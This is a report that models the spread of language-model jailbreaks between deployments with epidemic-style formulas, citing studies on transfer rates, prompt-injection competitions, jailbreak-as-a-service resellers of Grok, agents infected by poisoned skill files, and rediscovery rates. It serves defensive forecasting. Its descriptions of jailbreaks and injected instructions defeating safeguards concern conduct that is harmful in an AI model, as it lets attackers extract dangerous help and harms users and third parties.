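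A newer study, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), found that the relationship between similarity and transfer can reverse. It compared how 13 models represent harmful prompts, and used attacks in which a program searches for a string of characters to add to a request. Within a model family, these attacks transferred better between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, and it was also negative for three other measures of similarity.

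The two studies used different attacks and different measures, so both could be right. But an importation model mainly concerns jailbreaks that move between competing companies' models, and the evidence on similarity is mixed there. Similarity looks more useful for judging whether a jailbreak will work on a related model from the same developer.

Similar internal representations also don't guarantee that every kind of attack transfers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks made of internal numbers instead of words mostly failed on other models, even ones whose representations had the same size. Written jailbreaks, which people can post on a forum, do transfer.

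### Predicting susceptibility from a model's answers

Outsiders cannot inspect the internal representations of most commercial models, but they can compare the models' answers. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this for 82 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave every model the same prompts, converted the answers into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and used those numbers to measure how similar the models' answers were. They could then predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models that answered most similarly.

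Combining the map with the new model's own record on a few test attacks gave the best results. With 50 test prompts instead of the full 2,622, the combined method scored 0.94 at identifying the most susceptible quarter of models, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.25. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones for building the map.

The map helps most when there are few test results. With five prompts, it reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about five percentage points compared with using the test results alone. With 50 prompts, the reduction was only 0.3 points. An operator can easily run 50 tests on its own deployment, so the method is more useful to someone who has to compare many deployments.

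The prediction is also about a model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks, not whether a particular one transfers. It could provide a starting value of σ for a jailbreak that nobody has tried on the second deployment.

### Transfer between leading commercial systems

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests allow a rough estimate of how well jailbreaks transfer between heavily safeguarded systems. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had experts combine known techniques into 500 jailbreaks, without tailoring them to any one model, and tested them on four systems. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. By this standard, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5, 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

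The two larger numbers add up to 616, so at least 116 of the 500 jailbreaks must have been universal on both Grok and Gemini. This puts limits on the transfer probability:

| From | To | Share that was also universal there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 | 50–100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30–60% |
| Either | Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |

A jailbreak may have been universal in one field on the first system and in a different field on the second, so transfer within a single field could be lower. The zeros apply only to this set of jailbreaks, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported another that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a σ of 0.3 is plausible for one pair of leading systems and far too high for another.

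Transfer can also depend strongly on direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 464 participants and 13 models. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Like jailbreaks, they have to get past a model's training, but the victim is usually the user. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models.

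The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have made transfer look more common, but this would not easily explain why attacks transferred so much better in one direction.

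The similarity measure in the study of open-weight models cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions, and Angell and colleagues averaged their results over both directions. For an operator with strong safeguards, a new jailbreak for an equally strong competitor is much more worrying than one for a weak system. Most new jailbreaks are probably for weak systems, because those are easier to break.

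The subject of the request also matters. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at AISI, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A jailbreak could therefore transfer for one kind of request but not another. General capability is a poor guide to a model's resistance, since Davies found that it explained only about 10% of the variation between models.

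### Repeated trials are not separate chances

Treating trials as independent makes a low transfer probability look like a minor obstacle. Under that assumption, it only delays the jailbreak's arrival, as a cut in travel delays an epidemic's. If three trials in ten work (σ = 0.3) and the number of holders grows at λ = 0.1 per day, the jailbreak arrives about ln(1/0.3)/0.1 = 12 days later than it would if every trial worked (σ = 1).

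Now suppose that whether a jailbreak transfers is fixed for that jailbreak and the two deployments. Of all the jailbreaks made for A, 30% always work on B, and the other 70% never work in their original form, however many people try them. A jailbreak in the 30% works on B without the 12-day delay.

The probability that the jailbreak has worked on B by day *t* is

- 1 − exp(−(*m*σ/λ)(e^(λ*t*) − 1)) if the trials are independent
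- σ[1 − exp(−(*m*/λ)(e^(λ*t*) − 1))] if transfer is fixed

With one trial per holder every 200 days (*m* = 0.005), as in the first worked case, the two versions give these results:

| Day | Independent trials | Fixed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9% | 8% |
| 30 | 25% | 18% |
| 40 | 55% | 28% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 30% |

The forecasts are nearly the same for the first 20 days, because few trials have happened by then and the first one has a 30% chance of working in both versions. An operator interested only in the risk over the next week or two can ignore the difference. Over two months, the jailbreak is almost certain to arrive in one version and will probably never work in the other.

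If some jailbreaks transfer more easily than others, assuming independence and using their average σ for every trial can overstate the probability of arrival by a given date, but never understate it. This is because e^(−σ*x*), the probability of no arrival, is a convex function of σ, so its average is never less than its value at the average σ.

### Between independent and fixed

Real jailbreaks fall somewhere between the two versions. One reason is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1. In the prompt-injection study, attacks that had beaten a model often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on that model. On the Claude and GPT models, the reruns worked at least half the time.

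A single failure is therefore weak evidence, but several failures are strong evidence. Suppose 30% of jailbreaks transfer to B and, when one does, each trial works half the time. After five failed trials of the same prompt, the probability that it transfers is

0.3 × 0.5⁵ / (0.3 × 0.5⁵ + 0.7) = 1.3%

If the trials were independent, the five failures would reveal nothing about the sixth.

People also edit prompts that fail. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests had success rates below 10%. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to perform poorly because companies block them, so they mostly wrote new versions of the same techniques. Their 67 building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million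 ways. The 70% chance that a jailbreak never works applies only to its original wording, and people can try the same technique again in many other wordings.

Suppose rewording and lucky answers give the resistant 70% of cases a success rate of one trial in a hundred instead of zero. In the first worked case, jailbreaks that always transfer arrive on day 26 on average, and the resistant ones arrive on day 70. The average for all jailbreaks is day 57, which describes neither group well. The day 70 figure also assumes that the number of holders keeps growing for ten weeks, although many jailbreaks never spread that far. A forecast should therefore give the chance that a jailbreak arrives by a certain date, and the chance that it never arrives, instead of a single expected day.

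After a model is updated, earlier failed attacks may no longer help predict whether the next one will work, because it targets a different model. Newer versions are often harder to attack. Prompt injections that worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. But updates can also make a model more vulnerable. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in total for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, even though the number of expert-made jailbreaks that were universal for biology fell from ten to zero.

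### When many products use one model

Many companies build products on another company's model. If a jailbreak works on that model, every product without further safeguards becomes vulnerable at the same time.

Suppose ten products run on one model and a new jailbreak has a 30% chance of defeating it. On average, three products will be vulnerable, the same as for ten unrelated products with a 30% chance each. But the possible outcomes are very different:

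| | Ten unrelated products | Ten products on one model |
|---|---|---|
| None vulnerable | 3% | 70% |
| Some vulnerable, but not all | 97% | 0% |
| All ten vulnerable | 0.0006% | 30% |

Products that use the same model are not equally easy to jailbreak. Helm and colleagues gave one small open-weight model 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator writes for its product. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across the prompts. Cisco found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a drop of 45 percentage points in the success rate of attacks spread over several messages.

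Separate classifiers can add to the differences between products, and Angell and colleagues recommend such safeguards outside the model. They help less if the products all use the same classifier, since a jailbreak that gets past it on one product will probably get past it on the others.

All this suggests that, when assessing vulnerability, deployments with the same model and safeguards are closer to one population than to separate ones. If a jailbreak works on one product, an operator that uses the same model and safeguards should raise its own estimate of σ from 0.3 to nearly 1, even if nobody has tried the jailbreak on its product yet. Two cities, by contrast, can exchange travellers and still have separate outbreaks, because an infection in one does not make anyone in the other more susceptible.

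The products still differ in when someone first tries the jailbreak on them. In the example of ten products, suppose the jailbreak works on all of them every time, and each holder tries it on each product once every 200 days. With λ = 0.1, the average time to the first success is 9 days for any of the ten products and 26 days for a particular product. If the operator of that product heard promptly about a first success elsewhere, it could gain more than two weeks' warning.

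## Which assumptions about mixing fail when jailbreaks are shared online?

A metapopulation model assumes that infection passes from one person to another and that every infected person in a city is as likely to travel as anyone else. These assumptions about mixing often fail when people share jailbreaks online. People post jailbreaks to thousands of readers at once, leave copies online, keep some secret and sell access to others, and a few people do much of the sharing. Some of these habits can cut the predicted time for a jailbreak to spread from weeks to minutes.

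### One post can create thousands of holders

In the middle worked case, where each holder tries the jailbreak on deployment B once every 20 days and 30% of trials work, the mean arrival time was 17 days. Much of that time passes while there are only a few holders. If someone posts the jailbreak on a popular forum and 5,000 people become holders at once, together they make 250 trials a day, of which 75 work. The expected wait for the first success is then 1/75 of a day, or 19 minutes.

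In practice, readers arrive over time. If the same 5,000 people find the post at a steady rate over one day, the mean wait is three and a half hours. If transfer is fixed for each jailbreak, there is a 70% chance that the original wording never works on B, and otherwise the 5,000 holders need about six minutes. None of these answers depends on the growth rate λ.

The timing of a public post remains uncertain. Suppose ten friends share a jailbreak, each tries it on B once every 200 days, and there is a 5% chance per day that one of them makes it public. The mean arrival time is then about 15 days, and three-quarters of arrivals follow a public post. This average is close to the 17 days of the epidemic version, but the chance of arrival within the first week is 37% rather than 14%, and forecasters have no build-up to observe beforehand.

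The best evidence on how often online content spreads by broadcast comes from links on Twitter. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) reconstructed about a billion cascades from July 2011 to June 2012. A cascade starts when someone introduces a link and includes all the reposts that follow from it. The researchers mapped how each link passed between accounts by tracing every repost to the account that had most recently shown the link to the reposter.

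They then measured each tree's structural virality, which is the average number of steps between two people in it. If 100 followers repost a link from one account, most pairs of people are two steps apart, so the structural virality is about 2. If 101 people pass the link along a single chain, the average is 34.

About 99% of the posts came from the people who introduced a link or from their immediate followers. This mainly reflects how rarely links were reposted, since the average cascade had only 1.3 posts. The cascades that reached 100 posts, only one in 4,000, are more informative. They ranged from almost pure broadcasts to long branching trees. For images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was still below 3. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, roughly that of a branching tree three to four generations deep. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions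 have fewer large accounts to broadcast them.

A jailbreak that passes between small invitation-only servers may spread more like a petition than a Twitter link. But the study counted only people who reposted, and a broadcast also gives the jailbreak to people who never post it.

Broadcasts also make λ hard to estimate. In a sample Goel and colleagues chose to show the full range of cascades, the least and most viral cascades had growth curves of almost the same shape. A forecaster could therefore fit an exponential curve closely to a forum post's early views and predict continued growth, even though growth will stop once the forum's readers have seen the post.

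### A post stays where it is

When an infected traveller flies out, the source city has one fewer infected person, but taking a jailbreak to another deployment does not reduce the number of people who have it. This difference alone has little effect on arrival times, because the short formulas already rely on few infected people leaving. A more important difference is that patients recover, while a posted jailbreak can stay available. Shen and colleagues identified five jailbreaks that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

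Suppose 5,000 people read a post in its first week, five a day read it after that, and one reader in 10,000 gets the jailbreak to work on B. The chance that the jailbreak has reached B is 39% after a week and 46% after 240 days. If a popular account then shows the old post to another 5,000 people, the chance rises to 67%. A forecaster who treated the quiet months as the end of the outbreak would miss this increase.

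Jailbreaks can also work on newer models than the ones they were made for. The security firm 0DIN tested Anthropic's models against catalogues of known attacks and counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. These are the firm's own counts, but they suggest that a new model can be vulnerable to existing techniques on its first day.

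For a new deployment, the time until a jailbreak arrives is therefore measured from the day of release, no matter when the jailbreak was discovered. The same would be true of a disease reaching a city that opened in the middle of a pandemic. If 200 people each bring a different old jailbreak on release day, and each jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one works.

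Model updates can end the spread of an old jailbreak or lead people to rewrite it. The family of prompts that includes DAN stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues suggest may be due to repeated patching by OpenAI. They also found that the average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. The timing would make sense if people were rewriting prompts that had stopped working, but matching dates alone don't show that they were.

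### The most useful jailbreaks may be secret

Someone who has a jailbreak can choose whether to share it, unlike an infected person, who doesn't choose whether to be infectious. Publishing a jailbreak may shorten its useful life, since operators can read public posts too. People have the most reason to hide the techniques that work best, so the ones researchers find on public forums may be a poor sample of those in use.

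The requests on Discord to keep the Anarchy jailbreak off public platforms are one example. In a better-known case, a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced in July 2026 that he had a technique that worked on all flagship models, but he withheld it, according to a news aggregator. Such an announcement warns operators without giving anyone else the jailbreak, but it gives them nothing to test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true.

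Other people with jailbreaks look for private buyers. The security company ZeroFox found offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on a Telegram channel in June 2026. One person claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and gave no prices. Such claims are weak evidence that the techniques work. ZeroFox found no offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but the absence of offers on Telegram is only weak evidence that nobody has a jailbreak for them.

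Keeping a jailbreak secret stops the number of holders from growing, but it protects B only if the holders have little interest in B. Suppose ten people have a jailbreak, nobody else learns it, and three trials in ten work on B. If each holder tries it on B once every 200 days, the forecast mean time until it first works there is 67 days. If the holders are enthusiasts who each try it on B every other day, the mean is 16 hours.

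Secrecy also hides the start of the outbreak. If the jailbreak leaks after 30 days, there is a 36% chance that the occasional users have already made it work on B, and the enthusiasts almost certainly have. A forecaster who took the leak as day 0 would then be predicting a spread to B that had already happened.

### A few people do much of the carrying

The formula uses the average trial rate *m*, which is misleading if a few holders make most of the trials. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023, Shen and colleagues identified 28 (3.5%) that had kept working on them for over 100 days. These accounts spread nine jailbreaks each on average, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of the collection. The most active user posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

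Some of today's jailbreak experts are organised, including the members of BT6, which Pliny and a colleague discussed in an interview on the podcast Latent Space. BT6 is a collective of 28 people that vets its members for skill and integrity. It promotes "radical transparency" and open-source work, so expertise can be concentrated in a small group without being secret.

Suppose one holder in a hundred is an expert who tries every new jailbreak on B daily, while the others do so once every 1,000 days. The average trial rate is then 0.011 per holder per day. With λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the exact formula gives a mean arrival time of 30 days. If the discoverer is an expert, the mean falls to about three days, because that person alone makes one trial a day. Experts probably discover a large share of the jailbreaks for well-protected systems, so the average trial rate is a poor basis for forecasting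 the first days.

Experts also tend to try jailbreaking a model soon after it launches. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and 0DIN places Pliny's viral post about it within the next three days. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he claimed to have bypassed its safeguards using several AI agents. Anthropic answered that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak. Whether or not this counts as an arrival, the attempt came within days of the launch. The formula keeps *m* constant, but trial rates are probably far above their average in a model's first week.

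### Customers who never hold the jailbreak

Some people pay to use a jailbreak they never see. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown examined Kriminal, a chatbot service for criminals with paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that Kriminal, which has no model of its own, rents access to commercial models, attaches the same jailbreak to every request and sells the answers.

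The evidence is strongest for Grok. Kriminal's website code lists xAI's model as the main engine, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when ThreatDown's researchers asked. The code also lists Claude for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that nothing else confirms this and that the code does not show how Kriminal gets access.

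The business model predates Kriminal. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) describes a similar product, based on Grok, that someone posted on a crime forum in February 2025. Darktrace's director of AI strategy said in The Record that the security company was seeing a market for such services emerge.

When a jailbreak is resold, more people can benefit from it than can carry it to another system. Kriminal advertises more than 2,300 active users. If each of them held the jailbreak and tried it on B once every 200 days, and three trials in ten worked, the mean wait for the first success would be about seven hours. If only the seller held it and tried it at the same rate, the mean wait would be almost two years.

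Neither number is a good forecast, because a seller has little reason to test B while A still works. If A's operator fixes the jailbreak, the seller has to find another supplier quickly or lose its customers. The trial rate on B could then jump from almost nothing to many attempts in a single day. B's operator would need to know about the fix at A to predict this jump.

Customers can also easily become holders. When the researchers asked Kriminal's chatbot for its instructions, it printed the jailbreak in full. Any subscriber who asked the same question might have become a holder for about ten cents, the price of a message.

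A service like this could be easier to stop than thousands of independent users, because it sends its requests to each supplier through a business account. But ThreatDown notes that each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. A company that rents out a model may see odd requests without knowing what the customer sells, and the payment processor sees the payments without seeing the product.

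### How far the disease models can adapt

Real diseases also spread unevenly. During SARS, some patients infected dozens of people, while most infected few or none. Modellers call this superspreading, and the branching-process equation can include it. In that equation, *S*² is the chance that neither of two chains of infection reaches the second city, B. If one act of sharing creates *K* new holders, there are *K* + 1 chains, so *S*² becomes *S*^(*K* + 1). When *K* varies from post to post, the equation uses the average of *S*^(*K* + 1).

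This changes the results even when the average growth rate stays the same. The table uses the middle worked case, with λ = 0.1, *m* = 0.05 and σ = 0.3.

| New holders each time someone shares | How often each holder shares | Mean arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 10 days | 20 days |
| 9 | Every 90 days | 40 days |
| 5,000 | Every 137 years | 67 days |

Larger but rarer broadcasts make the average arrival later. In the last row, almost no jailbreaks get a public post, so B usually has to wait for the discoverer to succeed alone. The few that are posted arrive almost immediately. If broadcasting replaces steady sharing at the same average rate, most jailbreaks therefore take longer to arrive.

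Large broadcasts matter most, but they are so rare that a small collection of jailbreaks may not include any. If jailbreaks reached 100 reposts as rarely as links did on Twitter, a collection of 1,405 jailbreaks would have a 70% chance of containing none with that many reposts.

Goel and colleagues tried to reproduce their Twitter data by simulating a disease model on a network of 25 million accounts, a few of which had up to a million followers. In the best-fitting version, each post led to half a repost on average. Such outbreaks usually die out, but occasionally one reaches an account with a huge following. The model matched how often links became popular and the average structural virality of the large cascades, but its cascades varied less in shape than the real ones. Superspreading therefore corrects some of the disease model's errors but not all of them. Half a repost per post is also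 too few for sustained exponential growth, so the two-city formula has no suitable λ.

Changes in travel are manageable if they follow a known schedule. B's operator knows when it releases the model or takes it offline, and could use a high trial rate for the first week after release. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 2026. While the model was unavailable, the public's trial rate on it was zero, equivalent to a complete border closure. Changes are harder to handle when people react to events, such as when a seller changes supplier after a fix.

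| What people do | Change to the model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Post to many readers | Let one act of sharing create many holders | How many people read and copy each post, including the largest |
| Leave posts online | Add new readers over time, and start new deployments with the existing holders | Dated view counts, and tests of old jailbreaks on new models |
| Keep jailbreaks secret | Add a hidden group of holders | The group's size and trial rate, which outsiders cannot observe |
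| Specialise | Give experts their own trial rate | How often experts test each system, and how soon after release |
| Sell access | Count the seller as one holder whose trial rate jumps after a fix | Dates of fixes and of sellers' changes of supplier |

Adding experts to the model is probably the easiest fix, because many of them are publicly known and an operator can see what happens on its own system after a launch. Secrecy is the hardest problem to fix, because public data would not show whether a hidden group is closer to ten people or a thousand.

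### Measuring influence between venues

A Hawkes process avoids assumptions about who meets whom. It is a model of events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. Seismologists use the same idea for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For jailbreaks, the events would be posts, and the rate of posting in venue *i* at time *t* would be

*b*ᵢ + Σ *c*ⱼᵢ φ(*t* − *s*)

The sum runs over every earlier post, where *s* is the post's time and *j* is its venue. The background rate *b*ᵢ covers posts that no earlier post in the data caused. One post in venue *j* directly causes an average of *c*ⱼᵢ posts in venue *i*, and φ describes how those posts are spread over the following hours or days.

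Suppose each Discord post directly causes an average of 0.2 posts on Reddit, and each Reddit post causes another 0.5 there. Each Reddit post then starts a chain that averages two posts, including itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2). The Discord post therefore leads to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 Reddit posts in total, if Reddit posts don't cause new Discord posts.

Researchers estimate these numbers from the times of the posts, then calculate the probability that a post had a particular cause. If a Reddit post appears when the background rate is 0.1 per day and a recent Discord post adds another 0.3, the probability under the model that the Discord post caused it is 75%.

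Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) studied memes with this method in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*. They collected 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board over 13 months, and grouped images that looked alike. The 4chan board strongly influenced other communities because it produced so many memes, but The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, was more successful at spreading the memes it posted.

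The same distinction would be useful for jailbreaks. Without it, an operator with limited staff might watch the venue that produces the most jailbreaks, even though a smaller one is better at passing them on to its users.

The 2023 jailbreak collection is probably too small to fit a detailed model. It has 12 sources with dates, so the model would need 144 influence numbers and 12 background rates. With about 1,400 jailbreaks, that leaves about nine jailbreaks for each number, and the delays would still need to be estimated. Researchers could reduce the problem by combining sources into a few types, such as Reddit, Discord and websites.

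A hidden venue would also distort the model's results. If people on Discord and Reddit both copied jailbreaks from a private Telegram group, and those on Discord were usually faster, the results would wrongly show Discord influencing Reddit. The events in this model are posts, so to forecast a first success on B, researchers would have to add B's successful trials as another series of events, which only B's operator could provide.

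### Text that AI agents pass to each other

The disease model fits better when AI agents, rather than people, pass on a jailbreak. An agent may repeat harmful text from another agent's message without deciding to share anything, and the operator's logs record the contact.

*Agent Smith*, an early demonstration by Gu, Zheng and colleagues in 2024, simulated up to a million AI agents chatting in random pairs, with a doctored image placed in one agent's memory. The image made agents behave harmfully and pass it on, and almost all of them became infected. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model now long out of date, and the random pairing came from the simplest disease models. The simulation showed that exponential spread was possible, but not how likely it is among today's agents.

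In the first section's equation for paired agents, the number of infected agents grows by half each round if every contact between an infected agent and a clean partner has the full chance of infection (*a* = 1) and no agent recovers. One infected agent in a population of one million becomes more than half a million after 34 rounds.

In this setting an importation forecast could use measured inputs. A company could count its agents' chats with another company's agents, much as an airline counts passengers. Suppose the first company runs 100,000 agents, each of which has one chat an hour. With *a* = 0.2 and a recovery chance of *b* = 0.05, infections grow by 5% an hour. If one chat in 10,000 is with an agent at the second company, and those chats pass on infection as easily as the others, the two-city formula predicts that the jailbreak will arrive there after about 160 hours on average, or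 about a week. About 2,700 of the first company's agents would be infected by then, still a small share of the 100,000.

Not all agents mix like this. Many load skill files, text files of instructions that people download and reuse. In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) tested whether a jailbreak in such a file would affect the agent that loaded it. They built a question-answering agent, ran it on seven open-weight models and asked each model 270 forbidden questions.

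The models answered an average of 0.5% of the questions with a harmless file and 44.8% with the poisoned file. With the poisoned file, rates ranged from 13.7% for the most resistant model to 68.9% for the least. Disguising the text in two ways did not raise the average, and the order of the models barely changed. An automated classifier judged the answers, and the researchers have not yet checked its accuracy against human judgements.

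These figures measure how susceptible an agent is once it has loaded the file. Manjusha and Emani describe the jailbreak as propagating, but in their experiment it went from one file to one agent, and no agent passed it to another. A spread model would also need data on how often agents load files from strangers and whether they ever write infected files themselves. If agents only download infected files, the pattern is a broadcast again, and a popular file could reach thousands of agents without any of them infecting another.

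## Can the same jailbreak appear in two places without being carried?

An importation model attributes the first success on deployment B to someone who learned the jailbreak elsewhere. But a person who has never heard of it may find the same weakness by experimenting on B. Disease modellers can usually ignore this possibility, since the same new virus is very unlikely to arise separately in two cities within a few weeks. For jailbreaks, independent rediscovery could be common. (An expert who tries their own method on both A and B is carrying it, so that doesn't count.)

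### How often people rediscover software flaws

The closest measurements come from software security, where two research groups published estimates in 2017. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 flaws in four pieces of software, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties reported it to the developer.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
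|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most rediscoveries happened quickly. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month and 20.2% within three months. The true rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has published a fix, and because records are incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one team.

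*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reported a lower rate. It used records from a private group that finds flaws and keeps them secret to exploit them. The records covered more than 200 exploits, or programs that take advantage of flaws, from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group was holding in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

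Part of the difference comes from who was searching. Herr and colleagues measured overlap among people who report flaws to developers, often for a reward, while Ablon and Bogart measured overlap between a secretive group and the public, who may look for different flaws with different techniques. Neither study could count rediscoveries that the second finder kept secret.

The gap is also smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone discloses the flaw. Their model assumes a constant hazard, which implies a 13.5% chance of disclosure in the first year, close to the overall rate in the other study. The 5.76% figure is a median across years and seems to include exploits whose status nobody could establish.

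Both estimates predate AI tools that can search for flaws, so current rates may be higher. Rates also vary with difficulty. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its programmes and 28.1% of those one severity level down. Jailbreaks may follow the same pattern, with easy ones rediscovered more often than the most powerful ones.

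### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

Skilled testers need far less time to find a jailbreak than one might expect from these software figures. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said that his team at AISI took between 30 minutes and five hours to find one in models from different providers. He also described two models released six months apart, one of which took about ten minutes and the other over seven hours.

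That second comparison, the 40-fold increase mentioned earlier, is a poor measure of discovery because the ten-minute result came from a public attack the testers already knew. In this report's terms, they imported a jailbreak to the first model and discovered one for the second. It is unknown how long the first model would have withstood a team with no prior knowledge.

Testers could still develop jailbreaks within hours in 2026, at least for cyberattacks. AISI's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to launch. The testers developed some within hours, but they had extensive access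 that ordinary users lack.

Software can do some of the searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. The method had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking with only one complete success. It also got past a GPT-5 classifier without starting from a human-written attack. A search like this can find a weakness even if no existing jailbreak has reached the deployment.

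General-purpose models can also search for jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to jailbreak other models in more than 600 pairings. They removed the attacking models' safeguards, then gave each attacker up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

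The attackers followed methods that people had designed, so they were partly reusing known ideas. Still, the results suggest that an unchanged deployment becomes easier to jailbreak as better attacking models appear. The rate of rediscovery on an old deployment could therefore rise over time.

### Adding rediscovery to the model

Let *r* be the chance per day that someone finds the jailbreak on B unaided. (The same letter stood for a reposting rate in an earlier section.) The hazard of a first success on B on day *t* is then

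*m*σe^(λ*t*) + *r*

The first term is importation, which grows with the number of holders. The second is rediscovery, which stays constant. The probability that the jailbreak has not yet worked on B becomes

exp(−*a*(e^(λ*t*) − 1) − *rt*), where *a* = *m*σ/λ as before

In the middle worked case, the jailbreak arrived by importation on day 17 on average. If *r* is 0.05 per day, the chance that someone has found it unaided by then is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 17), or 57%. The chance that it has arrived by importation by the same day is 49%, and the chance that it has appeared by at least one of the two routes is 78%.

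The next table adds *r* = 0.05 to all three worked cases, with λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3.

| Trials on B per holder | Mean arrival, importation only | Mean arrival, both | Share of first successes that are rediscoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 200 days | 36.9 days | 16.2 days | 81% |
| One every 20 days | 17.0 days | 10.7 days | 53% |
| One every 2 days | 4.5 days | 3.8 days | 19% |

Rediscovery is the larger hazard until the number of holders reaches *r*/(*m*σ). That threshold is 33 holders in the first case, reached on day 35, and between three and four in the second, reached on day 12. In the third case, importation is the larger hazard from the start, because the discoverer alone is more likely to succeed on B than all the independent searchers combined.

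A value of 0.05 per day is high for software. The Android figure for the first month corresponds to about 0.005 per day, which would lower the chance of rediscovery by day 17 from 57% to 8%. The average exploit life in Ablon and Bogart's data corresponds to 0.0004 per day, which would lower the chance to below 1%.

For jailbreaks, *r* depends on how much searching people do. If an expert takes seven hours on average to find a jailbreak, B's users need to do a combined 21 minutes of expert searching a day to reach a rate of 0.05. If it takes 3,700 hours, they need to do 185 hours a day, which is the work of 23 people searching full-time.

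However, these times are for finding any jailbreak that works, while *r* counts only finds that use the technique spreading from A. If one find in ten uses it, people would have to search ten times as much to reach the same *r*. This lower rate matters for judging whether A's jailbreaks predict B's, but an operator who only wants to know when B will first fail needs the higher rate for any jailbreak.

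The combined formula also treats trials as independent. But if the jailbreak cannot work on B, nobody can find it there either. Suppose whether a jailbreak can work on B is fixed, 30% of A's jailbreaks can, and people find each of those on B at a rate of 0.05 per day. The chance of a rediscovery by day 17 is then 17% instead of 57%.

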